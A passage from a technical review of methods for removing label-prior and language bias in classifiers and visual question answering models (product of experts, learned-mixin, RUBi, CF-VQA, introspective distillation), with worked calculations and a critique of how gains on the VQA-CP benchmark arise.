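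The correction can also go into training. Menon and colleagues add τ · log π_y to the logits when they compute the loss and leave it out at test time. The sum f_y + τ · log π_y then acts as an ordinary model's logit, so f_y alone is that logit with the prior already subtracted. The two versions should give the same solution when the training problem is convex, but training a neural network is not, so they may end up with different parameters.

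Later papers examine the rule's assumptions. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) states that p(x | y) must be the same in training and test, and argues that this is hard to satisfy for rare labels because a few examples represent them poorly. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes an earlier method, LADE, that uses the label frequencies of the test data, so the test data need not be balanced. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) multiplies by the target prior and divides by the model's own prior, which is its average prediction, instead of by the training label frequencies. This raised the scores of six published methods on each of two image datasets by 0.22 to 1.67 points.

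Counterfactual debiasing differs mainly in using a prior that depends on b. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues subtract c times a bias-only model's output from the main model's output, so c has the same role as τ. If both outputs are log-probabilities, setting c = 1 divides by p(y | b) exactly. The subtraction works on an existing model without retraining.

### Product of experts

In 2019 three groups independently arrived at the training version with a prior that depends on b. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train a bias-only model first. For VQA-CP it receives only the question type, and for HANS only features that describe which words the two sentences share. They then train the main model, which receives the whole input, on a combined prediction:

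p̂(y) ∝ p_m(y) · p_b(y)

Here p_m is the main model's probability and p_b the bias-only model's. Clark and colleagues compute the loss on p̂ but update only the main model, and they use the main model alone at test time. This combination is a product of experts. For an example with correct label y, the loss is

L = −log [ p_m(y) · p_b(y) / Σ_k p_m(k) · p_b(k) ]

Each training step raises the main model's logit for the correct label in proportion to 1 − p̂(y). Suppose the main model initially assigns probability 0.5 to each answer and the bias-only model assigns 0.8 to "yes", so that p̂(yes) is also 0.8. The factor 1 − p̂(y) is then 0.2 for an example whose answer is "yes" and 0.8 for one whose answer is "no". In ordinary training it would be 0.5 for both.

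Among 100 such questions, 80 push the main model towards "yes" by 0.2 each and 20 push it towards "no" by 0.8 each. Both sides total 16, so they cancel and the model learns nothing from the answer frequencies alone. In ordinary training the totals would be 40 and 10, and the model would learn the prior.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, reach the same loss by training the main model to fit what the bias-only model leaves unexplained. They show that if the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1, the gradient for that example is zero and the main model learns nothing from it. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

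Training against a bias-only model leaves the main model with less to learn from. He et al. found that training converged slowly, so they trained BERT for eight epochs instead of four and their smaller networks for 80 instead of 30. The debiased models also lost some accuracy on ordinary test data, and the smaller networks lost more than BERT. A cruder variant, which deletes every example that the bias-only model gets right, lost much more.

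The loss also determines what the main model ends up estimating. Over many examples, cross-entropy is lowest when the combined prediction equals the true p(y | e, b). A flexible enough main model therefore moves towards

p_m(y) ∝ p(y | e, b) / p_b(y)

If the bias-only model is accurate, this is the model's prediction with the prior divided out. In the running example, p_m(yes) tends to 0.37, because 0.37 × 0.8 and 0.63 × 0.2 are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3. The loss is the logit-adjusted loss of Menon and colleagues with log p_b(y) in place of log π_y. A product of experts thus builds into training the subtraction otherwise done at test time, and the resulting model suits test data in which all labels are equally likely given b.

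Clark and colleagues justify the method differently. They split the input into the biased features and everything else, and assume that the two parts are independent given the label. Under that assumption,

p(y | x) ∝ p(y | rest) · p(y | biased features) / p(y)

so the main model should learn to predict from the rest. How plausible this is depends on what counts as biased. If it were the whole question, the assumption would be false, because among questions answered "yes", the images tend to show dogs when the question is about dogs. Clark and colleagues use only the question type, which leaves the dog in the other part. The result p(y | e, b) / p_b(y) holds without independence. What independence adds is that the main model's prediction no longer depends on b.

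In practice Clark and colleagues leave out the factor p(y), which amounts to choosing a uniform test prior over the labels. With the factor, the main model would suit test data in which b no longer predicts the label but the labels keep their overall frequencies. In MultiNLI the labels are equally common, so the factor makes no difference. For visual question answering, Clark and colleagues say they want to remove the overall answer frequencies as well.

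### Adjusting how much to divide

To see what happens when the independence assumption fails, Clark and colleagues added a token hinting at the label to the start of each MultiNLI hypothesis. The hint was right 90% of the time in 80% of the training examples and random in the rest. A second token, at the end of the hypothesis, marked which kind of example it was. The bias-only model received only the hint, while the main model received both tokens.

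For examples marked as random, the main model learned to lower its score for the hinted label to cancel what the bias-only model would add. On test data with random hints, it gave the hinted label an average probability of 22.5% for these examples, whereas an unbiased model would ignore the hint and give 33%.

Clark and colleagues' remedy, learned-mixin, varies the strength of the bias-only model from one example to the next:

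p̂(y) ∝ p_m(y) · p_b(y)^g(x)

The main model computes g(x), which is never negative, from its last hidden layer. In the experiment, g was close to 0 for examples marked as random and averaged 1.91 for the others, and the hinted label received 34.5%. But Clark and colleagues sometimes found that the main model set g to 0 everywhere and learned the bias itself. They therefore penalised the entropy of the bias-only part, which makes that part more peaked and so favours a larger g.

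By the same reasoning as before, the main model now moves towards p(y | e, b) / p_b(y)^g, so it divides out the prior raised to the power g. At g = 2, the model has the best rule for a reversed prior. The penalty raises g whether or not the training data favour a higher value. Clark and colleagues tuned the penalty's weight on the test set because no development set with a similar shift existed. They call this tuning an important caveat.

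VQA-CP reverses answer frequencies between training and test, so such tuning can favor dividing out too much of the prior. Results from Niu and colleagues fit this explanation. With the same underlying model, the penalty raised learned-mixin's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 48.8% to 52.0% but lowered it on VQA v2 from 63.3% to 56.4%.

The accuracy of the bias-only model's probabilities also matters, because the main model divides by them. If a bias-only model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 when the true frequency is 0.8, the main model over-corrects on every such question. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* adds a step between the two stages that rescales the bias-only model's probabilities to match observed frequencies. This significantly improved out-of-distribution results on four benchmarks for language inference and fact verification.

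Combining several bias-only models can have a similar effect. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) multiply the main model's predictions by those of several bias-only models, one for each known bias. If two bias-only models respond to the same cue, the main model divides out that cue twice. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also train the main and bias-only models together, but stop the bias-only loss from changing their shared parameters so that the main model does not learn the bias through them.

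### Masks, weights and softened labels

Other methods keep the bias-only model and change how it enters the loss. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) attaches a question-only branch to a visual question answering model during training. A sigmoid turns the branch's output into a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each answer, which multiplies the main model's logits before the loss is computed. In the paper's example, the question is what colour a banana is, and the mask favours "yellow". When the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.94 and lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06. When the banana is green, the mask raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20, so the main model learns more from that image.

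RUBi adds a second loss that trains the question-only branch to answer from the question. This loss does not update the question encoder, which the branch shares with the main model, so that the encoder does not learn the bias directly. Cadene and colleagues discard the branch at test time. Niu and colleagues later reinterpreted RUBi as a special case of their indirect effect, which keeps the branch at test time.

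RUBi does not exactly divide out the prior, because its mask multiplies logits, whereas a product of experts adds log-probabilities. Multiplying a logit of 5 by 0.2 gives 1 and makes the answer less likely, but multiplying a logit of −5 by 0.2 gives −1 and makes it more likely. Menon and colleagues object on similar grounds to methods that correct for rare labels by rescaling logits. If a rare label has a negative logit and another label has a positive one, no positive scaling can put the rare label first, but subtracting an offset can.

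Debiased focal loss, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues propose alongside their product of experts, leaves the prediction alone and gives each example a weight:

L = −(1 − p_b(y))^γ · log p_m(y)

They set γ to 2 throughout. An example to which the bias-only model gives the correct label with probability 0.8 then has a weight of 0.04, and one with probability 0.2 has a weight of 0.64. Clark and colleagues use the version with γ = 1 as a baseline. With a weight of this kind, the main model moves towards

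p_m(y) ∝ p(y | e, b) · (1 − p_b(y))^γ

With two labels, 1 − p_b(yes) equals p_b(no), and multiplying by it has the same effect as dividing by p_b(yes). Weighting with γ = 1 is therefore equivalent to dividing once by p_b, and debiased focal loss with γ = 2 to dividing by p_b squared.

With more labels, dividing and weighting can differ widely. In another version of their artificial data, Clark and colleagues used a hint that matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so it mostly ruled one label out. The bias-only model's probabilities are about 0.03 for that label and 0.485 for each of the others. Dividing favours the ruled-out label by a factor of 16, which offsets the hint exactly, while weighting with γ = 1 favours it by a factor of only 1.9. The product of experts did well on these data, while the weighted baseline did poorly.

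Confidence regularization aims at a different problem. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, observed that methods that shrink the influence of biased examples also lose accuracy on ordinary test data. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a bias-only model, and separately train a teacher, a model with the same design as the main one, in the ordinary way.
2. For each training example, let β be the probability that the bias-only model gives the correct label. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β and rescale them to sum to 1.
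3. Train the main model to reproduce these softened probabilities.

The softened probabilities are nearly uniform when β is close to 1 and equal the teacher's when β is 0. If the teacher gives three labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, a β of 0.8 softens them to roughly 0.47, 0.28 and 0.24. The main model still learns from every example, but its targets for the biased ones are less confident. Softening never changes which label is most probable, so confidence regularization does not divide out the prior.

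The table gives the probability of "yes" that each method produces in the running example, where the prior is 0.8 and the true probability given the question and image is 0.7. These values hold when data is unlimited, the main model is flexible, and the bias-only and teacher models are accurate.

| Training method | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 |
| Confidence regularization | 0.58 |
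| Product of experts | 0.37 |
| Weighting by 1 − p_b | 0.37 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.13 |
| Learned-mixin, g = 1 | 0.37 |
| Learned-mixin, g = 2 | 0.13 |

Only confidence regularization and ordinary training still answer "yes", which is the better answer while the prior holds. The MultiNLI results of Utama and colleagues are consistent with this. With a bias-only model given only the hypothesis, accuracy on ordinary development data was 80.5% for learned-mixin and 83.5% for the product of experts, compared with 84.3% for plain BERT and 84.6% for confidence regularization. Confidence regularization also gained as much on HANS as the product of experts did, so at least some of the improvement on challenge sets does not require dividing out the prior.

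### Weak learners as bias-only models

All of these methods require someone to know the bias in advance. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, address the case where the bias is unknown. They train a model of limited capacity on the full input, expecting it to pick up the shortcuts, and use it as the bias-only model in a product of experts. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, describe this weak model as a TinyBERT, a much smaller version of BERT. Two other ways to obtain a weak model are to train a full-sized BERT on a small part of the training data, or to build the weak model from the main model's shallow layers and train both at once, so no separate network is needed.

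A weak model learns whatever is easy to learn, which can include useful information as well as shortcuts. He and colleagues tested a classifier that sees the words of both sentences but not their order. It scored 81.2% on SNLI, compared with 61.8% for a BERT that saw only the hypothesis, and they argue that part of its success comes from real information about meaning. Dividing by such a model's predictions removes that information from the main model along with the shortcuts. Training can also fail to converge, as it sometimes did in Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments when they used the product of experts or debiased focal loss with a weak model trained on a subset of the data.

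Mendelson and Belinkov also tested whether debiased models still represent the bias internally. They trained a linear classifier to tell, from a language inference model's internal representation, whether every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The classifier was right 88.8% of the time for ordinary BERT and 93.6% of the time for a BERT debiased using focal loss and a TinyBERT, even though the debiased model did much better on the HANS examples where overlap misleads. They found the same trend with other debiasing methods and the other biases they studied.

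The formula for the main model suggests a reason. When evidence and biased input are not independent given the label, p(y | e, b) / p_b(y) still depends on b. A main model can approach this ratio only by representing the cue accurately enough to cancel the bias-only model's prediction.

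## Subtracting the question's direct effect in visual question answering

CF-VQA, which Niu and colleagues built on their causal graph, subtracts the language prior at test time. Unlike RUBi and learned-mixin, it keeps its question-only part after training and uses it to compute what to subtract.

### Branches, fusion and the constant c

The network scores a list of 3,000 candidate answers. A question branch reads only the question and gives each answer a score z_q, an image branch reads only the image and gives z_v, and a joint branch, which can be any ordinary visual question answering model, reads both and gives z_k. A fusion function h combines the three scores for an answer. Niu and colleagues test two versions, with σ for the sigmoid:

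SUM: h(z_q, z_v, z_k) = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k)

Harmonic: h(z_q, z_v, z_k) = log [Z / (1 + Z)], where Z = σ(z_q) · σ(z_v) · σ(z_k)

Training minimises the sum of three cross-entropy losses, one each on the fused score, the question score and the image score. Because the fused score includes the question branch, the joint branch can reduce the loss less by learning the prior, much as in a product of experts.

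To find out what the network would answer from the question alone, Niu and colleagues need a value for the missing image and the missing joint knowledge. They use one learned number c, the same for every answer, on the assumption that a model without information would guess at random. The test-time score is

h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(z_q, c, c)

which for SUM is log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k) − log σ(z_q + 2c).

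A fourth loss updates only c. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the model's full prediction and its prediction from the question alone. Niu and colleagues want the two predictions to be about equally sharp, since otherwise one would dominate the difference between them.

The subtraction is a division by a prior in disguise. Niu and colleagues turn the fused scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to 1. Exponentiating log σ(...) gives back σ(...), so the full prediction is proportional to σ(z_q + z_v + z_k) and the question-only prediction to σ(z_q + 2c). Ranking answers by the difference of the logarithms is the same as ranking them by

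p(answer | question, image) / p(answer | question)

This is the rule for balanced test data, with the model's question-only prediction as the prior. The constant c controls how peaked that prior is. If c is large and positive, σ(z_q + 2c) is close to 1 for every answer, so the prior is flat and the subtraction has no effect. If c is very negative, the prior approaches the softmax of the question scores.

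The paper's supplement, *Supplementary Materials for “Counterfactual VQA”* (2021), argues that the subtraction fails at both extremes of c, because for very negative c the subtracted term goes to minus infinity for every answer and can be treated as one constant. This seems to be a mistake, because log σ(x) is almost equal to x for very negative x. The subtracted term is then about z_q + 2c, which preserves the differences in z_q between answers. The correction disappears only when c is large and positive.

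### The green bananas, worked through

Suppose a model is asked "What color are the bananas?" about a photograph of green ones. The question branch gives "yellow" 3 and "green" 0, the joint branch gives "yellow" 1 and "green" 2, and the image scores and c are all 0. These numbers are invented, but the calculation uses the paper's SUM formula.

| Answer | z_q | z_k | Sum | log σ(sum) | log σ(z_q) | Test-time score |
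|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3 | 1 | 4 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | 2 | −0.13 | −0.69 | 0.57 |

The plain sum picks "yellow" by 4 to 2, and the subtracted score picks "green". (The joint branch alone would also pick "green".)

Now suppose the bananas are yellow. A sigmoid is always below 1, so log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k) is always below 0, and it follows that

test-time score < −log σ(z_q + 2c)

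Nothing about the image appears on the right-hand side. Each answer has a ceiling that the question and c fix in advance, and the ceiling falls as the question score rises:

| z_q + 2c | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 |
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.007 |

Even if the bananas are clearly yellow, "yellow" cannot score above 0.05. "Green" scores higher than "yellow" once its joint score exceeds 0.1, even if the joint score for "yellow" is 10 or 100. An answer that the question strongly suggests can therefore win only when the other branches give almost no support to any other answer. This does little harm to accuracy on a benchmark where the usual training answer is mostly wrong.

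The ceiling also favours answers that are unusual for the question. If "purple" has a question score of −3 and a joint score of 1, its test-time score is log σ(−2) − log σ(−3) = 0.92, which beats "green" at 0.57 although the joint branch prefers "green". Niu and colleagues wanted the question to help by ruling out answers that are not colours, but in the SUM version the question branch does the opposite. Among answers with the same positive support from the image, the one with the lowest question score ranks highest, so ruling out "skiing" depends on the joint branch, which also reads the question.

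This may explain an error that Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2023) show in *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering*. For a picture of a woman and a cat and the question "Is she eating?", CF-VQA answers "cat" with very high confidence. "Cat" is hardly ever the answer to such a question, so it has a high ceiling, while "yes" and "no" have low ones.

The harmonic fusion mostly avoids the problem. Its test-time score can be rearranged as

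log σ(z_v) + log σ(z_k) − 2 log σ(c) + log [(1 + σ(z_q) · σ(c)²) / (1 + Z)]

The question score now matters only through the last fraction, which always lies between ½ and 2. In the banana example, the ceilings are 0.93 for "yellow" and 1.10 for "green", so "yellow" can win when the banana is yellow. But the final score depends so little on the question branch that it is close to the score from ignoring that branch at test time. The subtraction should therefore add little.

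### RUBi and learned-mixin as natural indirect effects

Ignoring the question branch at test time is what Cadene and colleagues do in RUBi and Clark and colleagues do in learned-mixin. Niu and colleagues show that this, too, is a causal effect in their sense, the natural indirect effect, which withholds the question from both terms. RUBi's fused score in training is z_k · σ(z_q). Replacing z_q with c throughout gives

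z_k · σ(c) − c · σ(c) = σ(c) · (z_k − c)

Since c is the same for every answer, this ranks answers exactly as z_k does. For learned-mixin, the fused score is log σ(z_k) + g · log σ(z_q). Withholding z_q makes every term except log σ(z_k) the same for all answers, so the ranking is again that of z_k.

With the question left in both terms, the total indirect effect for RUBi is

z_k · σ(z_q) − c · σ(z_q) = (z_k − c) · σ(z_q)

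The change adds a few lines of code and one learned parameter. Niu and colleagues report that it raised RUBi's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 47.11% to 54.69%. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 68.65% to 89.90% and on number questions from 20.28% to 32.39%, while accuracy on all other questions fell from 43.18% to 42.01%.

In this formula the question narrows the choice of answers. An answer that makes no sense for the question has σ(z_q) near 0, so its score is near 0 whatever its joint score. Asked "Is this area large or small?", plain RUBi ranked "old" and "yes" first, while the modified version answered "small" with a probability of 94.6%. The modified version also tended to give vaguer answers. Asked "What are those round green things?", RUBi gave "peas" a probability of 97.3%, while the modified version favoured "vegetables". When z_k is below c, the sign flips and a typical answer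 scores lower than an untypical one. The total indirect effect can therefore raise or lower an answer's score for being typical, depending on the fusion function and on c, and the causal graph determines neither.

For learned-mixin the same replacement gives

log σ(z_k) + (g − c_g) · log σ(z_q)

where c_g is the weight g when the joint knowledge is absent. Training has already divided out the prior to the power g, so adding back (g − c_g) times the log prior leaves a division by the prior to the power c_g, provided the sigmoid outputs behave like probabilities. This constant thus has the same role as τ in logit adjustment. Niu and colleagues found that the best c_g improved learned-mixin by more than 8 points on the VQA-CP v2 test set, but their Kullback-Leibler term failed to find that value. They suggest that it fails because c is a score for an answer and c_g is a weight between branches.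 A further obstacle is that the best power depends on the answer frequencies in the test data, which the training loss has no access to.

### Where the points come from

The paper's ablations use three joint models: a stacked attention network (SAN), the bottom-up and top-down attention model (UpDn), and S-MRL, a simplified version of MUREL. The table gives percentage accuracy on VQA-CP v2 for S-MRL with SUM fusion.

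| | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-MRL trained in the ordinary way | 37.09 | 41.39 | 12.46 | 41.60 |
| Trained with all branches, joint branch alone at test | 48.27 | 74.60 | 20.96 | 41.96 |
| Trained with all branches, with subtraction | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 |

About 62% of the gain, 11.2 of 18.0 points, comes before any subtraction, from training the joint branch next to a question branch and then dropping the question branch, as RUBi does. Niu and Zhang (2021), in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, scored the same kind of model with all its branches kept and no subtraction, and it reached 37.10%, no better than the plain baseline. The full model still has the prior, and the debiasing comes from what is removed at test time.

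Yes/no questions supply most of the improvement. Based on the overall and per-type accuracies, they make up about 29% of the test questions, and the rise in their accuracy from 41.39% to 90.61% accounts for roughly 14 of the 18 points. "Other" questions, over half of the test set, account for about 2 points, nearly all from the subtraction. That gain depends on the joint model and the baseline run. With UpDn, CF-VQA scored 44.97% on "other" questions, above the 41.72% of the baseline that Niu and colleagues trained themselves but below the published UpDn result of 46.05%.

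On VQA-CP v2, the subtraction raised the accuracy of every joint model by 6 to 7 points with the SUM fusion. With the harmonic fusion, it added only about 2 points, as expected from the rearranged formula, and on VQA-CP v1 it lowered the accuracy of UpDn from 55.75% to 55.16%. Removing the image branch made little difference to S-MRL, whose accuracy fell from 55.05% to 54.52% with SUM and rose from 51.27% to 52.68% with the harmonic fusion.

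The results are far more sensitive to how the model represents a missing input. Niu and colleagues replaced the single constant c with one constant per answer. These constants either followed the answer frequencies in the training data or were learned freely.

| Constants for missing input | SUM | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every answer | 55.05 | 51.27 |
| Following the training frequencies | 38.06 | 46.29 |
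| Learned freely for each answer | 27.52 | 31.27 |

The published S-MRL baseline, which has no debiasing, scores 38.46%. With the SUM fusion, neither alternative to the uniform choice improves on it, and free constants score 11 points lower. Niu and colleagues say that the uniform choice guarantees a "safe" estimate of the question's direct effect. Free constants probably fail because minimising the Kullback-Leibler term can fit them to how common each answer is overall, so the subtraction removes more than the question's contribution. All three choices are compatible with the same causal graph, so a sceptic can fairly say that the meaning of "no image" was chosen by benchmark score.

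### Introspective distillation

Niu and Zhang set out to recover the accuracy that these methods lose when the training prior still holds. Their remedy, introspective distillation, trains a new model on a mixture of the labels and the subtracted predictions, and chooses the mixture separately for each training example:

1. Train a model such as CF-VQA and freeze it. For each training example, compute its ordinary prediction, with all branches, and its subtracted prediction.
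2. Measure the cross-entropy loss of each prediction against the label. Call them L_ord and L_sub.
3. Set the weight w = L_ord / (L_ord + L_sub).
4. Train a student, which is just the plain baseline model without extra branches, to reproduce w · (true label) + (1 − w) · (subtracted prediction).

If the prior alone gives the right answer, the ordinary prediction has a low loss. With L_ord = 0.1 and L_sub = 0.9, w is 0.1, so the student learns mostly from the subtracted prediction. For a question about a green banana, where L_ord might be 1.5 and L_sub 0.5, w is 0.75 and the student learns mostly from the label. On the VQA-CP v2 training set, 9.6% of examples had a weight below 0.05, compared with 0.4% on VQA v2, whose answers are more balanced.

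In the table, "teacher" is the debiased model and "student" is the model distilled from it. CSS is a version of learned-mixin that also trains on counterfactual examples.

| Teacher | VQA-CP v2: teacher | VQA-CP v2: student | VQA v2: teacher | VQA v2: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | 47.60 | 48.54 | 61.16 | 61.86 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 52.01 | 51.31 | 56.35 | 62.05 |
| CSS | 58.95 | 60.17 | 56.98 | 62.57 |
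| CF-VQA | 55.05 | 55.17 | 60.94 | 63.40 |

The CF-VQA student keeps its teacher's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 and slightly exceeds the ordinary S-MRL baseline's 63.12% on VQA v2. These results come from separate models, one trained on each dataset, so they do not show that a single model does well under both distributions. A fairer check uses 8,000 questions that Niu and Zhang held out from the VQA-CP v2 training set, on which the student scored 59.96% and its teacher 57.86%.

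Niu and Zhang's ablations suggest that the weighting matters less than the distillation. A student trained only on CF-VQA's subtracted predictions, without labels, reached 55.40% on VQA-CP v2 and 62.62% on VQA v2, which is about two thirds of the recovery on VQA v2. The weights add the rest for CF-VQA. They add more for learned-mixin, raising the student from 59.09% to 62.05% on VQA v2 but lowering it by 1.6 points on VQA-CP v2. Weighting labels and subtracted predictions equally for every example did worse on VQA-CP v2, at 50.71% for CF-VQA, so choosing the weights per example has some value. For RUBi, the weakest teacher, they used a cruder rule that sets each weight to 0 or 1. They chose between the two rules by how well the teacher debiases, which they knew from the test set.

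The method also worked on text. Niu and Zhang trained BERT on questions from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD whose answers lie in the first sentence of the passage. On test questions with answers elsewhere, BERT found the exact answer 10.95% of the time, learned-mixin 71.31% and its student 72.14%. On questions with answers in the first sentence, the student scored 79.21% and plain BERT 77.87%. The prior here is the position of the answer, and where it still holds, both debiasing steps reduce accuracy little, if at all.

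### Variants since 2023

Number questions remained an open problem for CF-VQA, and Vosoughi and colleagues made their largest gains there. Their model, PW-VQA, has a different causal graph, in which the true answer causes both the image and the question, and the annotator's experience is an unobserved confounder. PW-VQA still computes CF-VQA's difference of two fused scores, but with a new fusion function. In their derivation, the subtracted term keeps the real image score, z_v, and blanks only the joint score, so that the subtraction also removes bias from the image. Their inference formula blanks the image too, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

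With S-MRL, PW-VQA scored 60.26% on VQA-CP v2. Compared with CF-VQA, accuracy rose from 21.50% to 59.13% on number questions and from 45.61% to 45.99% on "other" questions, but fell from 90.61% to 88.09% on yes/no questions. Much of the gain on number questions comes from the fusion function. With SAN as the joint model, the new fusion alone raised number accuracy from 12.4% to 37.6%, and the rest of the method raised it to 57.7%. Vosoughi and colleagues set the fusion's free exponent α to 1.5 after trying 11 values between 1 and 2. They describe their validation as running on the test split, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

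Two 2023 papers combine the subtraction with other techniques. *Overcoming Language Priors with Counterfactual Inference for Visual Question Answering* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds counterfactual training data and splits training into two stages. CopVQA, from *Causal Reasoning through Two Layers of Cognition for Improving Generalization* (2023), uses CF-VQA as one of its base models and adds sets of expert modules, selecting among them for each input. *Eliminating the Language Bias for Visual Question Answering with fine-grained Causal Intervention* (2024) returns to RUBi's design. It trains the main model with a question-only branch and a second branch that counters bias from context, then removes both at test time. In the terms of Niu and colleagues, this means answering by the natural indirect effect.

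Since 2025, researchers have applied the idea to large multimodal models, which write their answers instead of choosing from a list. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) treats the misleading text and image context as the mediator, and therefore keeps the natural direct effect, whereas Niu and colleagues keep the total indirect effect. *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework* (2026) uses the CF-VQA formula unchanged and presents it alongside visual contrastive decoding, which compares a model's output for the real image with its output for a noisy copy. The noisy copy is another way to represent a missing image and, unlike c, needs no training.

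## What the gains on VQA-CP consist of

A model can raise its score on VQA-CP by making better use of the image, or simply by avoiding the answers that were common in training. Test accuracy alone does not distinguish the two. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, by Damien Teney and colleagues, measured how much avoidance alone can achieve and criticised three habits among researchers who use the benchmark:

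- They exploit the way VQA-CP was built. For each question type, the test answers are roughly the inverse of the training answers, and most methods take advantage of this, by design or by accident. Some even use the question types with which the makers of VQA-CP split the data.
- They choose models by test accuracy, because VQA-CP has no validation set. This is riskier than on an ordinary benchmark, since the settings that suit reversed answers can be very different from those that suit the training data.
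- They measure in-domain accuracy on a second copy of the model, which they retrain on VQA v2. In that dataset "yes" and "no" are about equally common, so a method that inverts the training frequencies has little to invert.

When the test data has an inverted prior, the best rule divides the model's answer probabilities by the square of the training prior. A researcher who tunes the strength of a correction on the VQA-CP test set will therefore tend to over-correct without intending to, and retraining on VQA v2 then hides the damage.

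### Baselines that exploit the reversal

Teney and colleagues held out 8,000 questions from the VQA-CP v2 training set and tested the same trained model on these and on the official test set. They compared ordinary training of the UpDn attention model with four deliberately crude methods:

- Random answers: draw an answer with the frequency it has in training for that question type.
- Inverted random answers: draw it with a probability proportional to one divided by that frequency, after discarding very rare answers.
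- Masked top answer: train UpDn as usual, then discard its highest-scoring answer at test time and return the next one.
- Random images: add a copy of each training question with the image from another question, and penalise the model for giving the correct answer a high probability there. A weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Each cell below gives accuracy on held-out training questions, then accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test set. The last two rows are results that Niu and colleagues reported for CF-VQA.

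| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, ordinary training | 64.73 / 38.82 | 79.45 / 42.98 | 49.59 / 12.18 | 55.66 / 43.95 |
| Random answers | 37.62 / 10.44 | 70.10 / 25.87 | 32.79 / 9.27 | 10.55 / 2.57 |
| Inverted random answers | 24.35 / 31.81 | 55.36 / 83.25 | 11.12 / 49.30 | 0.00 / 0.02 |
| UpDn, top answer masked | 30.90 / 40.61 | 44.12 / 82.44 | 25.00 / 27.63 | 20.85 / 22.26 |
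| UpDn, random images, λ = 5 | 59.28 / 51.15 | 70.66 / 75.06 | 43.06 / 24.30 | 53.40 / 45.99 |
| UpDn, random images, λ = 12 | 54.24 / 55.37 | 64.22 / 83.89 | 34.40 / 41.60 | 50.46 / 44.20 |
| CF-VQA, harmonic, with UpDn | 65.47 / 49.74 | 79.09 / 74.81 | 45.86 / 18.46 | 57.86 / 45.19 |
| CF-VQA, SUM, with S-MRL | 57.86 / 55.05 | 66.24 / 90.61 | 44.98 / 21.50 | 53.38 / 45.61 |

Inverted random answers use only the first few words of the question, yet they beat every earlier published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. This is possible because answer frequencies change between training and test. For example, if "yes" is correct for 90% of training questions of some type and 10% of test questions, the method answers "no" 90% of the time and is right on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the test questions, close to the 83.25% it scored on real yes/no questions.

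On yes/no questions, masking the top answer mostly turns "yes" into "no" and "no" into "yes", which raised UpDn's score from 42.98% to 82.44%. The two figures add up to more than 100% partly because the VQA metric can give credit for both answers when annotators disagree. The survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023) shows a question for which "yes" scores 1.00 and "no" scores 0.67.

The random-image penalty is the closest of the four to published debiasing methods. It lowers the probability of a question's correct answer when the question is paired with an unrelated image, so it pushes common answers down most often, and it can keep doing so after the prior is gone. At λ = 12 it reached 55.37% on the test set, slightly more than CF-VQA's best result, while held-out accuracy fell by 10.5 points. When Teney and colleagues retrained the same method on VQA v2, the loss appeared to be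 only 2.7 points, from 59.93% to 57.24%.

Correcting for label frequencies can also produce gains without a bias-only model or a causal graph. *Loss re-scaling VQA* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2020) treated the language prior as ordinary class imbalance and weighted each answer in the loss according to the training statistics. This improved six existing models on VQA-CP.

### CF-VQA on held-out questions

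CF-VQA's best version on VQA-CP v2, with SUM fusion and S-MRL, scored 90.61% on yes/no questions in the test set and 66.24% on held-out ones. The images come from the same source, so a model that answered from the image alone should do about equally well on both. The 24-point lead on the test set means that the model favours answers that were rare in training. The random-image method at λ = 12 has a similar lead of 20 points. The SUM subtraction puts a ceiling on answers that the question strongly suggests, which would produce this preference.

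Results on the held-out questions of VQA-CP suggest that CF-VQA over-corrects language bias. Niu and colleagues concluded that it does not, because it stayed accurate on VQA v2, where the same version scored 81.13% on yes/no questions. But that figure comes from a model trained on balanced answers.

The harmonic version with UpDn gives a better result. Its yes/no accuracy is similar on both sets, at 79.09% and 74.81%, as expected if the prior no longer decides the answer. Its overall held-out accuracy is 65.47%, close to the 64.73% that Teney and colleagues measured for ordinary UpDn. The two figures come from different papers and sampling error on 8,000 questions is about half a point, so there was probably no measurable loss. Test accuracy was 11 points higher than Teney and colleagues' baseline. This gain without a measurable held-out loss is the strongest evidence that part of CF-VQA's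 improvement is real. Most of that part comes from training with a question-only branch, since the subtraction adds less than 2 points in this version.

### The questions that guessing cannot answer

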